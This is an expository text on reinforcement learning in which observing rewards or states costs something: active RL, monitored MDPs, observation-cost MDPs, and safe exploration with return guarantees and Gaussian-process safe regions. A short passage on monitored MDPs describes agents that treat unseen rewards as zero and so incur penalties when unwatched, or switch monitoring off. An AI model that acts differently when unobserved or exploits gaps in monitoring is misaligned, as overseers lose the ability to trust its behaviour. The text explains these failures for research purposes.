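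Test results can also show that every candidate model is wrong. Suppose the laboratory runs 100 tests and 8 machines break. If the owner started from even odds, she would now put the chance of "sturdy" at 56 per cent, as if both types were still plausible. But a sturdy type would produce 8 or more breaks in only about one batch in a thousand, and a fragile type would produce 8 or fewer about as rarely. The machine is probably neither type, with p near 0.08. More tests would not lead her to that conclusion through Bayes' rule, which can only move probability between the candidates she has listed.

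More simulator calls would not correct a faulty simulator, so the planner could end up with a precise guarantee that holds for the simulated river but not the real one. Taleghan and colleagues acknowledge that in real applications all the parameters for costs and plant spread may be known only approximately. They suggest using some of the saved calls to test how much the best policy depends on these parameters. If a small change in how seeds drift changes the best treatment for a stretch of river, the planner should next pay for a field measurement of that drift.

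## Decide when to keep paying while the agent is at work

The machine's owner could get the laboratory's results before she chose a speed. Other information becomes available only as the work goes on. Doctors have to examine a patient after treatment to learn whether it worked, and someone has to look inside a machine to learn whether it is still in adjustment. An agent in this position has to decide repeatedly whether to pay for information.

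### Rewards that cost money to see

Krueger, Leike and colleagues (2016), in *Active Reinforcement Learning: Observing Rewards at a Cost*, study an agent that sees its rewards only if it pays. In each period it picks an action and decides whether to pay a query cost c to see what the action earned. The reward counts towards its total either way. (Epshteyn and colleagues had used the name "active reinforcement learning" for a different problem.)

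Schulze and Evans (2018), in *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, give the example of a medical trial with two cheap treatments. Having doctors evaluate the outcome costs £5,000 per patient, and after 200 patients the average results are almost equal. At some point another evaluation isn't worth £5,000, but standard methods for choosing between treatments cannot find that point because they leave out this cost.

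In the simplest version there is only one state, and the agent chooses among K actions for n rounds. Krueger and colleagues measure its performance by

Regret = average of Σ (μ* − R_t + c × Q_t)

where μ* is the mean reward of the best action, R_t is the reward in round t, and Q_t is 1 if the agent pays in that round and 0 if it doesn't. Fees count as losses, so an agent that finds the best action at great expense can still do badly.

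The fee changes how fast the regret must grow. If two actions have mean rewards that differ by Δ, it takes roughly 1/Δ² observations to tell them apart. When rewards are free to see, each try of the worse action loses Δ, so the agent loses about 1/Δ in total while learning. An agent that never learns which action is better loses about nΔ over n rounds. The regret is largest when these two losses are equal, at Δ = 1/√n, and it is then of order n^(1/2).

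With a fee of c per observation, learning which of the two actions is better costs about c/Δ², however small the gap Δ between them. This equals nΔ, the loss from taking the worse action in all n rounds, when Δ is the cube root of c/n, and the regret is then of the order of n^(2/3). Ignoring constants, a fee of 1 raises the worst-case regret from 100 to 464 over 10,000 rounds, and from 1,000 to 10,000 over a million rounds. The regret per round still shrinks towards zero, but more slowly than it would without a fee.

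These rates don't determine whether the agent should pay a particular fee. In the one-state problem, the best plan is to pay for some number of rounds and then stop for good. If the agent doesn't pay, it starts the next round with the same information and one less round in which to use it, so information that wasn't worth the fee before still isn't.

For example, suppose the owner runs her machine gently with a lubricant that earns 6 per period. A new lubricant earns either 7 or 4, with equal probability. Her dealer settles the accounts only when the business closes, so she has to pay an accountant 2 to find out what one period earned. She has m periods left and, for simplicity, doesn't discount.

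Trying the new lubricant once and paying the accountant costs her 2.5 on average, 0.5 in lower income and 2 for the fee. In return, she has an even chance of earning 1 more in each of the remaining m − 1 periods. This is worthwhile only with at least seven periods left. Trying the new lubricant without paying the accountant would be worse than either alternative, because she would lose 0.5 and learn nothing.

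The argument for stopping permanently doesn't carry over to an MDP with several states, because an agent may pass through states where knowing the reward is useless before it reaches one where the reward matters. The agent also sees where its actions lead without paying, so in some problems it should first learn the transitions and then pay only for the rewards that affect its choice of route.

### Why the usual exploration rules never pay

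Ambrogioni pointed out that posterior sampling never leads an agent to buy information. Optimistic planning has the same flaw, because it too treats its current model as known. Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action directly from experience, teaches the agent not to pay, because an action with the fee always earns c less than the same action without it.

Valuing each observation on its own makes the agent stop too early, as it did for the owner who was fairly sure her machine was sturdy. Planning over all possible beliefs would give the right answer, but even when rewards are always 0 or 1, the number of belief states grows like n^(2K) for K actions and n rounds. There are about 2.6 million states for two actions and 40 rounds, and 10⁴⁸ for six actions and 10,000 rounds.

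Krueger and colleagues propose a rule that compares the price of changing one's mind with the amount at stake. The agent pays if

c × m < α × (expected regret from committing to the current best action now)

Here m is an estimate of how many observations in a row it would take for another action to catch up with the current best, and α controls how readily the agent pays. Once the left side is larger than the right, the agent commits to the current best action and never pays again.

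For rewards of 0 or 1, they estimate m as 2 × [(T + 1) × gap]², where T is the number of observations of the trailing action and the gap is how far its average trails. One more observation moves an average by about 1/(T + 1), and increases and decreases partly cancel, so closing a gap twice as large takes four times as many observations. An action that trails by 0.1 could catch up in about two more observations if it has been observed nine times, but would need about 200 if it has been observed 99 times.

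At a fee of 2, those observations would cost 4 and 400. With α at 1, an agent that expected to lose 50 by committing now would pay in the first case and stop in the second. The rule applies to a whole run of observations, so the agent doesn't reject the first one just because it can't change the decision by itself.

The 2016 experiments had 10,000 rounds and fees of 2 and 50. The rule was never quite the best method, but its performance held up better than its competitors' when the fee changed. In a test with six actions, it did slightly better than stopping at a fixed time chosen for that problem, and its results depended much less on how it was set.

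### Rewards that are never worth a fee

Some states occur whatever the agent does. For example, every game of chess begins from the same position. The agent should never pay to learn the reward for being in that position, because it would add the same amount to every strategy's total reward.

Schulze and Evans illustrate this with two mazes. In Late Fork, the agent walks down a corridor and chooses between two exits at the end. It should pay to learn only the rewards at the fork. In Early Fork, the choice comes first and each branch is a corridor. The rewards all along both corridors affect the choice, so the agent should pay to learn all of them.

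Krueger and colleagues tried two ways of choosing how often to pay in an MDP. The first pays for an action in a state on the first N visits, and picks N by simulating the agent's whole career in worlds drawn from its posterior. The second calculates a separate number for each action in each state:

N(s, a) = k × E × VOI / c

E is the number of episodes left, k sets how eager the agent is to pay for information, and VOI is the expected gain per episode from knowing a reward exactly. An unavoidable reward has a VOI of zero, so the agent never pays to learn it.

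Krueger and colleagues ran 4,096 episodes in each of three small environments. The VOI method did better than the simulated N in a corridor with a fork at the end, where it didn't pay for information about states the agent had to pass through. In a chain with a reward only at its far end, the VOI method earned more but spent so much on fees that the simulated N did better. Never paying did remarkably well in the chain when the fee was 10, which they attribute to the difficulty of the task and to a prior that was already optimistic about the rewards. They don't regard these experiments as a rigorous test.

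### Search through future purchases

Schulze and Evans reduce the problem to a Bayes-adaptive MDP. Every action has a paid and an unpaid version, and only the paid version updates the agent's beliefs about the reward. The agent can then use Bayes-adaptive Monte Carlo planning to choose between them, and with enough simulations this finds the optimal plan.

With a realistic number of simulations, the standard version almost never paid for information. It searches part of the future in detail and estimates the rest by following a simple policy learned from real observations. That policy ignores what the agent learned earlier in the same simulation. If one action had produced a reward ten times out of ten in the simulation, the policy would be just as likely to pick the other. Information therefore looked useless, so the agent didn't buy any, and the simple policy never had real observations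 to learn from.

The improved planner, BAMCP++, lets the simple policy learn within each simulation and averages several simulated futures before deciding which branch to search further. Schulze and Evans tested both planners on two actions with success probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8, a fee of 0.5 and up to 40 trials. With more than 15 trials, BAMCP++ mostly scored close to an agent that always took the better action and paid for three observations. The standard planner did little better than choosing at random.

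Even BAMCP++ was unreliable when few trials remained. With 15 trials, its estimates after 100,000 simulations still favored not paying over paying on the first trial. This is wrong, because the agent can do better by paying only on the first trial, then keeping the action if it succeeds and switching if it fails. Under the experiment's prior, this plan raises the expected success rate on the other 14 trials from 0.5 to 0.625, a gain of 1.75 for a fee of 0.5. BAMCP++ undervalued paying because an observation helps only if the agent uses it well afterwards, and in most of the simulated futures the agent didn't.

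In larger tests, Schulze and Evans compared BAMCP++ with two versions of Q-learning. One paid on the first N visits, and the other used a form of Krueger and colleagues' stopping rule. The fee was again 0.5, and the table gives average returns after fees:

| Task | BAMCP++ | First N visits | Stopping rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 random MDPs | 60.2 | 55.7 | 48.5 |
| Late Fork, length 4, 30 episodes | 28.2 | 26.1 | 25.1 |
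| Late Fork, length 4, 50 episodes | 45.2 | 46.3 | 41.7 |
| Early Fork, length 5, 30 episodes | 23.8 | 23.7 | 22.8 |
| Early Fork, length 5, 50 episodes | 32.9 | 42.9 | 39.3 |

BAMCP++ was ahead on the random problems and the shorter tasks. On the longest task, which has ten states and 250 steps, it fell well behind because it had to search far more possible futures with the same number of simulations per step. Paying on the first N visits wastes money at the start, but a long task leaves plenty of time to earn it back.

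The test conditions also favoured that simple rule, because no reward was much noisier than the others and one value of N suited them all. If some rewards had varied a thousand times as much as others, the agent would have needed many more observations of the noisy ones.

### When the agent can't simply pay

Paying doesn't always let an agent see a reward. Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues (2024), in *Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, describe a household robot that gets feedback from its owner and from sensors. The owner may be out, the sensors may not cover the whole house, and a request for feedback may fail. The researchers model the process that controls feedback as a second MDP, the monitor, with its own states, actions and rewards. The agent tries to maximise the sum of the task and monitor rewards, although it doesn't always see the task rewards.

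The separation makes clear that spilling water is just as bad when nobody is watching, which an agent can miss if it treats unseen rewards as zero. In one of the paper's examples, an agent moves among three places, A, B and C. Going from B to A gives a reward of -10 and coming back gives 2, while going from B to C gives -1 and coming back gives 1, so moving between B and C is better. But if the agent asks for monitoring only on the way back from A, and counts the unseen -10 as zero, each round trip to A appears to gain it 2.

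Parisi and colleagues tested several ways of handling unseen rewards on a nine-cell grid, where the goal gave a reward of 1, some cells gave a penalty of 10, and monitoring gave a penalty of 0.2 per step. An agent that counted unseen rewards as zero walked straight through the penalty cells with monitoring off. An agent that ignored every step with an unseen reward learned to keep monitoring on all the time. In the version where a button controlled monitoring, this agent moved at random whenever monitoring was off.

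The only method that worked in all three versions of the task kept a running average of the rewards it had seen for each action in each cell, and used this average whenever the reward was hidden. Once the agent had learned enough, it could do without monitoring. Parisi and colleagues prove that this method converges to an optimal policy if the agent can keep returning to every state, every reward is visible some of the time, and the monitor never shows a false reward. When rewards were noisy, an agent that always saw them learned up to twice as fast.

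The button makes exploration harder. *Beyond Optimism* (2024) points out that the best policy in such a task is to go straight to the goal with the monitoring off, but that to learn this policy the agent must first press the button, which lowers its reward. The agent has to press it even when many rewards elsewhere are visible.

### Rewards that nobody will ever see

An optimistic agent will keep trying forever to see a reward that is never visible. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) therefore makes the agent assume the lowest possible value for any reward it has not yet seen. On its own, this assumption would discourage the agent from looking for rewards that it could see with a little more effort, so the method also sets aside some episodes in which the agent's only aim is to see rewards for the first time.

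In those episodes the agent needs to know how likely another try is to reveal the reward. After n tries without success, the method uses an upper limit on that chance:

1 − e^(−β/n)

where β is a confidence setting. With β = 3, the limit is 0.95 after one try, 0.26 after ten and 0.03 after a hundred. The agent thus gradually loses interest in rewards that refuse to appear. In the practical version, the number of these episodes grows with the logarithm of the total number of episodes, so the search becomes ever rarer but never quite ends.

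They also give the first limit on how many steps an agent in a monitored MDP acts badly compared with the best policy under the pessimistic assumption. The limit is proportional to 1/ρ, where ρ is the lowest chance of seeing any reward that is visible at all, so it doubles if a sensor works half as often. They prove that no method can avoid this dependence in a simpler problem with one state. But like the PAC-MDP guarantee for optimistic algorithms, the limit doesn't rule out the agent falling into a trap.

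In experiments, the method beat the best earlier one on 43 of 48 benchmark problems and did about as well on the other five. On a grid where monitoring showed the reward only 5 per cent of the time, the agent still learned to reach the treasure and avoid the cells whose rewards were never visible. Telling the agent in advance how the monitor worked reduced the number of steps it took by 30 per cent. The cells with invisible rewards had the worst possible reward, so the pessimistic assumption was correct. Kazemipour and colleagues acknowledge that the earlier method would eventually have learned to avoid them if it had started with pessimistic estimates.

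Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2026) try to infer the invisible rewards from similar visible ones in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*. They trained a neural network to predict the rewards of a plant-watering robot in a room with more than 10²¹ possible states. The robot got feedback only in the left half of the room, but it watered the plants properly in both halves, and the network's errors were about the same size in each. If the robot had treated every state separately, it could never have known whether to water plants on the right.

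The same ability led the robot to make mistakes when the experimenters put cacti only in the right half. Watering a cactus carried a penalty of 1, but the robot never saw it. It watered the cacti about as often as the plants, even though it could tell them apart.

To fix this, they trained 500 networks from different random starting points and planned using the ones that predicted the lowest rewards. In each round of planning, the most cautious version drew ten networks and used only the one with the lowest prediction. Networks trained on the same data tend to make similar predictions about familiar plants but not about unfamiliar ones, so this method makes the robot cautious mainly about unfamiliar plants. A robot with a single network watered one unfamiliar plant about four times per episode. With the new method, that plant got about a fifth as much water, while ordinary plants got more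 than before.

This test was easier than the one with hidden cacti because cacti now also grew in the monitored half, so the networks had already seen a plant that the robot shouldn't water. If all 500 networks had made the same mistake about an unfamiliar plant, their agreement would have made the robot confident instead of cautious.

### Pay to read the state

The average reward of an action stays the same, so the agent can stop paying once it has learned that average. But the state of a machine keeps changing, so the agent may need to pay for a new reading when the last one goes out of date.

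Suppose the owner runs her machine gently, and it slips out of adjustment with probability 0.1 at the end of each period. It then produces worthless parts until someone resets it. She can't tell by looking at the outside of the machine or, because her dealer pays late, from her income. An inspection costs 2 and includes a reset if the machine needs one. Between inspections, she has only a belief about whether the machine is still in adjustment, with probability 0.9 one period after an inspection, 0.81 after two and 0.73 after three.

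A belief assigns a probability to every possible state. A planner that can't see the state has to choose an action for each possible belief instead, and there are infinitely many beliefs. This problem is called a partially observable MDP, and large ones are very hard to solve.

Reisinger and Tam (2023), in *Markov decision processes with observation costs*, make the problem manageable by assuming that the agent can change its action only when it pays for a reading. Between readings it keeps doing the same thing, so its belief depends only on the last state x it saw, the action a it chose then, and the number of periods n since. The planner needs a value only for each combination of these three. That value is the larger of two numbers:

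- Wait: expected reward this period + γ × v(n + 1, x, a)
- Read: −c + average over the current state x′ of max over b of [ r(x′, b) + γ × v(1, x′, b) ]

If the agent waits, it collects the reward without seeing it and its information becomes one period older. If it reads, it pays the fee, sees the state and picks the best action for that state.

For the owner's machine, the best plan is to inspect after a fixed number of periods. The values, counted from just after an inspection, are:

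| Inspect | Value |
|---|---|
| Every period | 42.0 |
| Every 2 periods | 48.6 |
| Every 3 periods | 49.2 |
| Every 4 periods | 48.5 |
| Every 10 periods | 41.5 |
| Never | 31.6 |

Free inspections would bring the value back to 60. Inspecting every period costs almost as much as letting the machine run uninspected for ten periods at a time.

The state includes the number of periods since the last reading, so the method can also be used when a reading is long overdue. Reisinger and Tam mention long waiting times in the British health service, which delay both scans and treatment. When they applied their method to a model of HIV treatment, the results agreed with the original ones for that model, but the recommended behaviour was qualitatively different after a long gap between observations.

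The assumption that actions stay the same between readings suits treatments that a doctor wouldn't change without a new test, but not a driver who can steer from memory for a few seconds. If the agent could choose among three actions in each of ten periods without a reading, it would have to compare 59,049 sequences of actions.

### When the chance of slipping is also unknown

Reisinger and Tam extend their model to unknown parameters, and the equation still represents a choice between waiting and taking a reading. Each reading still shows the present state, but it now also provides evidence about how the state changes.

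Suppose the owner's machine slips with probability either 0.02 or 0.2 per period, and both are equally likely. If she knew the probability was 0.02, she would inspect every six periods, for a value of 55.2. If she knew it was 0.2, she would inspect every two periods, for a value of 45.8. If she must commit to one interval permanently, three periods is best and gives an average value of 48.8.

She doesn't have to settle on one, because she also learns about the chance of slipping from the inspections, at no extra charge. If she first inspects after three periods and finds the machine out of adjustment, the probability that it is the steadier type falls from 0.5 to 0.11, and she should inspect more often from then on. If it is still in adjustment, the probability rises to 0.65. She can't gain more than 1.6 by learning this way, since someone who knew the machine's type from the start would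 average only 50.5.

Inspections give her weaker evidence than watching the machine all the time would. If she finds a fault, she doesn't know when the machine slipped, and the longer she waits to inspect, the less she learns from finding a fault. After 100 periods, either type would probably be out of adjustment.

### Choose the action first, then decide whether to look

A planner can save a great deal of calculation by first choosing an action as if it will know the state from the next period on, and then deciding whether a reading is worth the fee. This works well if readings are cheap or if the same action is best over a wide range of beliefs.

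A planner that expects to know the state for free goes wrong when one action would make inspections unnecessary. Suppose running the machine hard earns 10 but makes it slip with probability 0.3, running it gently earns 6 and never makes it slip, and an inspection costs 7. With free resets, this planner values hard running at 100 and chooses it. With the inspection fee, hard running is worth at most about 56 under any inspection schedule. Gentle running needs no inspections and is worth 60, so the planner loses about 4 by leaving out future fees.

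Planning for the worst case can also distort the decision to look. Suppose now that a reading costs 1, a reset costs 3, and the owner can reset the machine without looking first. She estimates a 0.4 chance that it is out of adjustment, in which case leaving it alone would lose her 6 this period. Considering only this period, she should look first, because that costs 1 + 0.4 × 3 = 2.2 on average, while leaving the machine alone costs 2.4 on average and resetting it without looking costs 3.

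If she now allows for a chance as high as 0.8 and plans for it, looking first costs 3.4, while resetting without looking still costs 3. Being less sure of the model makes her look less often, because in the worst case she is already fairly certain what she would find. As with the laboratory's tests, she could plan for the worst case when choosing actions but use her best estimate to decide whether to look. In this example, that would cost her at most 0.4 more if the worst case were true.

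### When looking does damage

So far a reading has cost only money. But a biopsy can injure the patient, and an app that keeps asking people about their health may annoy them so much that they stop following its advice. This damage may not appear until long after the reading, so the fee doesn't include it.

Suppose the owner's machine again slips with probability 0.1 and inspections cost 2, but each inspection also has a 5 per cent chance of cracking the casing, which ruins the machine. The best interval between inspections is now four periods instead of three, and the value is 44.3. Each inspection adds an expected loss of 5 per cent of that value, or 2.2, to the fee, so its real cost is about 4.2. An owner who considered only the fee would still inspect every three periods and get 43.4.

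The damage matters more when the machine needs less attention. If the machine slipped with probability 0.02, and each inspection cost nothing but had the same 5 per cent chance of ruining it, inspecting every period would give 41.4, compared with 50.8 for never inspecting. Free information can hurt on average here because the owner can ignore what the inspector tells her but not a cracked casing.

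Monitored MDPs don't represent this kind of damage directly, because in Parisi and colleagues' model the monitor doesn't change the environment, although the agent's actions in the environment can affect the monitor. A modeller could enter the expected damage as a cost of monitoring, which would have to include all the income the owner might lose later. It is simpler to treat the inspection as an ordinary action in the machine's MDP, with its own chance of leading to "broken". The planner then weighs the damage against the benefit as it does for any other action.

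If the owner doesn't know how often inspections crack the casing, that probability is another unknown parameter, and inspecting her own machine to estimate it could crack the casing. She could ask the inspector for his records of other machines and learn something about the risk without adding to it.

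## Explore within safety limits

Many exploration algorithms, such as R-MAX, give the agent a bonus for novelty. The bonus draws the agent towards whatever it knows least about, including places it can never leave.

Suppose the laboratory has established that the owner's machine is fragile, with p = 0.2, and an R-MAX agent now runs it using this figure. The agent hasn't been told what a broken machine earns and has never tried anything with one, so it values "broken" at 100, the highest possible value. Running the machine hard then also looks worth 100, whatever p is. Knowing p therefore gives the agent no reason to avoid a break, and it runs the machine hard until it breaks.

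Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, trace the problem to the assumption of ergodicity, that the agent can get from any state to any other. Most guarantees for exploration depend on this assumption, but most physical systems would break before an agent had explored much of them. A robot helicopter, for example, can't recover on its own after a crash. A human beginner at first lifts a model helicopter barely off the ground, so that it would still land safely if the engine were switched off.

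### Being able to get home

Moldovan and Abbeel define safety as the ability to return. The agent explores from a home state until a recall comes at a random time, with probability 1 − γ at each step. It then switches to a return policy. The exploration plan is safe if some return policy satisfies

average over models of Pr( the agent gets home after the recall ) ≥ safety level

The average uses the agent's current beliefs about the model, and the user chooses the safety level.

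For the machine's owner, "home" is a working machine. If she runs it hard for one period and then gently, the recall comes before any break with probability 0.1, so she loses the machine with probability 0.9p. The chance that the machine still works at the recall is 0.982 if it is sturdy and 0.82 if it is fragile, an average of 0.901. If she always runs it hard, the average falls to 0.60.

At a safety level of 0.9, running hard for one period is therefore acceptable, but running hard permanently isn't. A list of forbidden actions can't define safety because an action may be safe once but unsafe if the agent keeps repeating it.

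The return policy also has to be the same for every model. Suppose the way back is on the left in one model and on the right in another, and the agent can't tell which model is true. Both models have a way back, but the agent may turn the wrong way.

The planner also cannot use the average transition probabilities. Suppose a gate on the way back is either always open or always locked, with equal probability. In the average model, each attempt to open it succeeds with probability 0.5, so an agent that keeps trying is certain to get through. The actual probability of getting through is only 0.5, because a locked gate stays locked however many times the agent tries.

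The definition has two weaknesses. First, it averages over beliefs, so one hard period meets the 0.9 level even though a fragile machine reaches only 0.82. Second, the safety level limits the risk of each plan but not the total risk of all the plans. In Moldovan and Abbeel's algorithm, the agent makes a new plan after every step and treats its current state as home. An owner who did the same at a level of 0.9 would run the machine hard for one period. If it survived, she would be more confident that it was sturdy, so another hard period would also pass the check. She would run it hard in every period, and the chance that it was still working when the business closed would be 60 per cent.

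### A stricter limit that is easier to check

Deciding whether any plan meets a given safety level is NP-hard. Moldovan and Abbeel prove this by turning a type of logic puzzle that is NP-hard to solve into a map. The puzzle lists conditions on true-or-false variables, and each condition can be satisfied in three ways. On the map, each condition is a stage on the way home, and the agent can pass it only through a place corresponding to one of those three ways. The agent has some chance of getting home exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

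They therefore replace the safety limit with a stricter one. The planner uses the average transition probabilities after all, but subtracts a penalty for uncertainty about each action:

penalty(s, a) = Σ over s′ of the average of max(0, mean of P(s′ | s, a) − P(s′ | s, a))

The penalty is zero if the agent knows the probabilities. If a move is either always possible or always impossible, and the agent thinks it is possible with probability q, the penalty is 2q(1 − q), which is largest when q = 1/2. The result is never higher than the true chance of getting home, so any plan that passes this test also meets the original limit.

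The planner first solves an ordinary MDP to find the return policy with the best penalised chance of getting home from each state. It then finds the exploration policy with the highest rewards and bonuses among those that meet the safety limit. It can solve both problems as linear programs. The method can add a safety limit to any exploration algorithm that uses bonuses.

The penalty makes the calculation more cautious than necessary. For one hard period at even odds, the penalty is 0.09, and the calculated chance of keeping the machine is 0.82, although the true chance is 0.901. An owner who requires a safety level of 0.9 would have to reject the plan even though it meets that level.

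### Two kinds of rough ground

Moldovan and Abbeel first tested the method on grids in which every square had a random height from 1 to 5. The agent could drop down any cliff but climb only one level at a time, so it could get stuck on low ground. When it entered a square, it saw the heights of the surrounding squares. The bonus for a move was proportional to the number of unknown squares it would reveal.

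In one grid, an R-MAX agent with this bonus was stuck after its third move. Across randomly generated grids, agents with the safety limit uncovered a larger share of the map than agents without it. A safety limit can increase exploration here because an agent that gets stuck stops exploring. There were 1,000 trials on the smallest grids (100 squares) but only 20 on the largest (1,600 squares).

Their second test used height data from a part of Mars measuring 2 km by 1 km, divided into squares of 20 metres. The simulated rover could go down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5, and it could measure distant heights less accurately than near ones. It explored for 15,000 steps at each safety level. The table shows how far this reduced the entropy, or total uncertainty, of its height map:

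| Safety level | Reduction in entropy | Planning time per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 | 5.9 seconds |
| 0.90 | 12,660 | 10.9 seconds |
| 0.70 | 35,975 | 4.6 seconds |
| No limit | 3,214 | 1.6 seconds |

Without a safety limit, the rover soon got stuck in a crater. Even at the strictest level in the table, it learned more than twice as much, and accepting more risk then increased the gain almost fivefold. A rover that met the 0.98 level only in the average model did as badly as one with no limit, as we would expect from the gate example.

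The table gives only one figure for each level, so it can't show how often a rover at 0.70 would be lost. A space agency with one rover would want to know that before choosing the level with the best map.

### The percentile guarantee when data are scarce

Moldovan and Abbeel describe Delage and Mannor's earlier percentile method as a safe exploration algorithm for normally distributed uncertainty about rewards and transition probabilities. They object that its guarantees are accurate only if the uncertainty about transitions is small.

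The objection is sound when transitions are uncertain. The method then maximises an approximate average, and the accuracy of the approximation depends on how often the agent has tried its least-tested action. There is no guarantee if the agent has never tried some action, as is usually the case when it still has to explore.

This choice can go wrong in the machine example. Suppose the owner starts with every value of p equally plausible, and her log shows one break in 40 periods of hard running. The approximate average for hard running is 72.9, so the method recommends it. But at 90 per cent confidence, she can rely on only 54.8 from hard running, compared with 60 from gentle running. If the log instead shows ten breaks in 400 periods, the frequency is the same, but she can rely on about 74 from hard running, which is then the right choice by both measures.

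The description of the method is less accurate. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues present the method with a normal distribution only for unknown rewards and a Dirichlet distribution for uncertain transitions. Lobo and colleagues note that the Dirichlet distribution approaches a normal one as data accumulate, under certain conditions on the prior. The description is therefore most accurate when there is a lot of data, which is also when the objection matters least.

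A percentile policy limits the risk of a low return, whether or not the agent can get home, while Moldovan and Abbeel's method limits the risk that the agent can't get home. Their limit holds with any amount of data, but only on average over the agent's beliefs, which may be wrong. For example, an owner who wrongly believed the machine had a 1 per cent chance of being fragile would calculate a 0.98 chance of keeping it after one hard period. If the machine is fragile, the true chance is 0.82.

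### Enlarge the region known to be safe

An agent can also start somewhere safe and extend its range gradually, using what it measures in one place to judge the places nearby. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) presents an algorithm for this called SafeMDP. The agent knows where each move leads, but not which places are safe. Each place has a safety score that the agent can measure with some error, and it must never visit a place whose score is below a threshold.

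The method needs the score to change gradually. If it can change by at most L per metre, an unvisited place counts as safe when some place already known to be safe satisfies

lower limit on its score − L × distance ≥ threshold

Suppose the owner's machine has a dial with ten speeds instead of two. It is safe as long as its vibration stays at or below 10, and measurements at setting 3 show that the vibration there is at most 4. If vibration can rise by at most 2 per setting, she knows that settings 4, 5 and 6 are safe before she tries them. Readings there may then show that higher settings are safe too.

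A place qualifies only if it is safe, the agent can reach it from the current safe region, and the agent can return from it through places already known to be safe. Without the last condition, a rover could drive down a gentle slope into a crater and find no safe way out.

SafeMDP estimates the scores with a Gaussian process, a statistical model in which nearby places tend to have similar values. After each measurement, the model gives every place an estimated score and a standard deviation. The agent then looks for safe places where a favourable reading would enlarge the safe region, travels to the one with the widest confidence interval, and measures again.

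Turchetta and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the agent has at least a chosen probability of never visiting an unsafe place. With the same minimum probability, it also finds the whole region it can safely reach, up to a set accuracy, after a finite number of measurements. This guarantee covers the entire exploration, whereas Moldovan and Abbeel's safety level covers one plan at a time.

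They tested the algorithm on Martian terrain at the same coordinates, in an area of 120 by 70 metres divided into one-metre squares. The rover could climb slopes of up to 30 degrees, but the algorithm used a limit of 25 degrees to leave a margin. After 525 measurements, it had explored over 80 per cent of the region it could safely reach, without entering the crater.

The method needed all its parts. When the rover considered slopes but not whether it could get back, it soon had no safe route to its next target. When it ignored only slopes, it tried to cross the edge of the crater. Random exploration also led to an unsafe move. A rover that always measured the most uncertain safe move made no unsafe moves but explored only a small part of the region.

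The experiment, however, used much narrower confidence intervals than the proof requires. For a 5 per cent chance of failure, the proof requires intervals that extend hundreds of standard deviations either side of the estimate by the hundredth measurement. Those in the experiment extended 1.4 standard deviations, which leaves about an 8 per cent chance that the true value for a given move is below the lower limit, even if the model is right. Turchetta and colleagues chose this setting to show that a less cautious rover could be safe in practice, and they accept that it aims at safety for each step, not for the whole journey.

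### When the smoothness assumption fails

Turchetta and colleagues acknowledge that no method can guarantee safety without some prior knowledge about the safety score, such as that it can't jump suddenly. On the owner's dial, setting 5 might make the machine resonate and vibrate at 15. Readings at settings 1 to 3 would give no sign of this, so her rule would still class setting 5 as safe. She would discover the mistake only by turning the dial to 5.

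She could protect herself by assuming that vibration may rise faster. But if she allows for a rise of 7 per setting, setting 4 could reach 11, which is over the limit, so she can never move beyond setting 3. Choosing too low a value of L can destroy the machine, while choosing too high a value prevents all exploration. Two readings that differ by more than L allows prove that it is too low, but measurements can't prove that it is high enough for places the agent hasn't visited.

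Turchetta and colleagues had to tune the model's settings for the Mars test to get both safety and enough exploration. An operator whose rover is on unmapped ground can't check the settings against the true terrain in advance. The researchers report no test in which the smoothness assumption was false, so their results don't show how much damage a sudden change in the terrain would do.

Later methods explore less. *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* (2019) keeps a pessimistic and an optimistic estimate of the safe region. In the worst case, it should end with the same region as SafeMDP, but its definition of that region allows more efficient exploration.

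SafeMDP also assumes that the agent knows where its moves lead. SageDynX, a more recent method from *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025), removes this assumption and explores only where the task requires it. The agent first makes an optimistic plan, ruling out only policies that would be unsafe under every plausible model of its movements. This plan shows which unexplored areas might be worth reaching. The policy the agent then follows must be safe even under the most pessimistic plausible model. If the agent finds nowhere informative to go, it returns to the safe region.

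The pessimistic plan also gives a lower limit on performance, so the agent can stop exploring once that limit is close enough to the optimum, without learning the rest of the region accurately. The theory guarantees performance close to that of the best policy starting from the best state in the safe region. If exploration takes a lot of time or resources, this is a more useful aim than learning the whole region. The agent still needs a safe place to start and a reliable set of plausible models.

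None of these methods helps an owner whose machine has only two speeds and gives no warning before it breaks.

### What a safety limit costs

Bench tests let the owner set a safety limit without risking her own machine. Suppose she starts from even odds, pays 0.5 per test, and runs her machine gently if any test machine breaks. After n tests, the overall chance that she will run a fragile machine hard is

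0.5 × 0.8ⁿ

The first factor is the chance that the type is fragile, and the second is the chance that it passes every test. With six tests, the best batch without a safety limit, the chance of both is 13 per cent. She needs eleven tests to bring it below 5 per cent, to 4.3 per cent. The limit therefore lowers her expected net gain by about 1.4, from 4.55 to 3.13.

The limit costs much less if she tests one machine at a time and stops at the first break. Fragile machines then usually fail before she has paid for the whole series:

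| Limit on running a fragile machine hard | Tests needed | Net gain, one batch | Net gain, one at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8 | 4.26 | 5.35 |
| 5% | 11 | 3.13 | 5.00 |
| 2% | 15 | 0.98 | 4.01 |
| 1% | 18 | −0.85 | 3.11 |

The gains are measured against running the machine hard without any tests, which is worth 60.23. A 1 per cent limit rules out that option. If the laboratory sells tests only in batches, buying eighteen would leave her with an expected 59.4, so she would do better to buy none and run the machine gently for 60. If she can buy them one at a time, the same limit leaves her with 63.3.

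Part of the cost comes from false alarms. A sturdy machine has a 20 per cent chance of breaking at least once in eleven tests and a 30 per cent chance in eighteen. If it does break, the owner runs it gently and forgoes 24.75.

She also has to be clear about which probability the limit applies to. The 4.3 per cent is the chance, before any tests, that she will end up running a fragile machine hard. If all eleven tests succeed, there is still an almost 10 per cent chance that the machine is fragile. She needs fifteen clean tests to bring that chance below 5 per cent. Either limit is reasonable, but an owner who takes 4.3 per cent to be the risk after eleven clean tests will think the risk is about half what it is.

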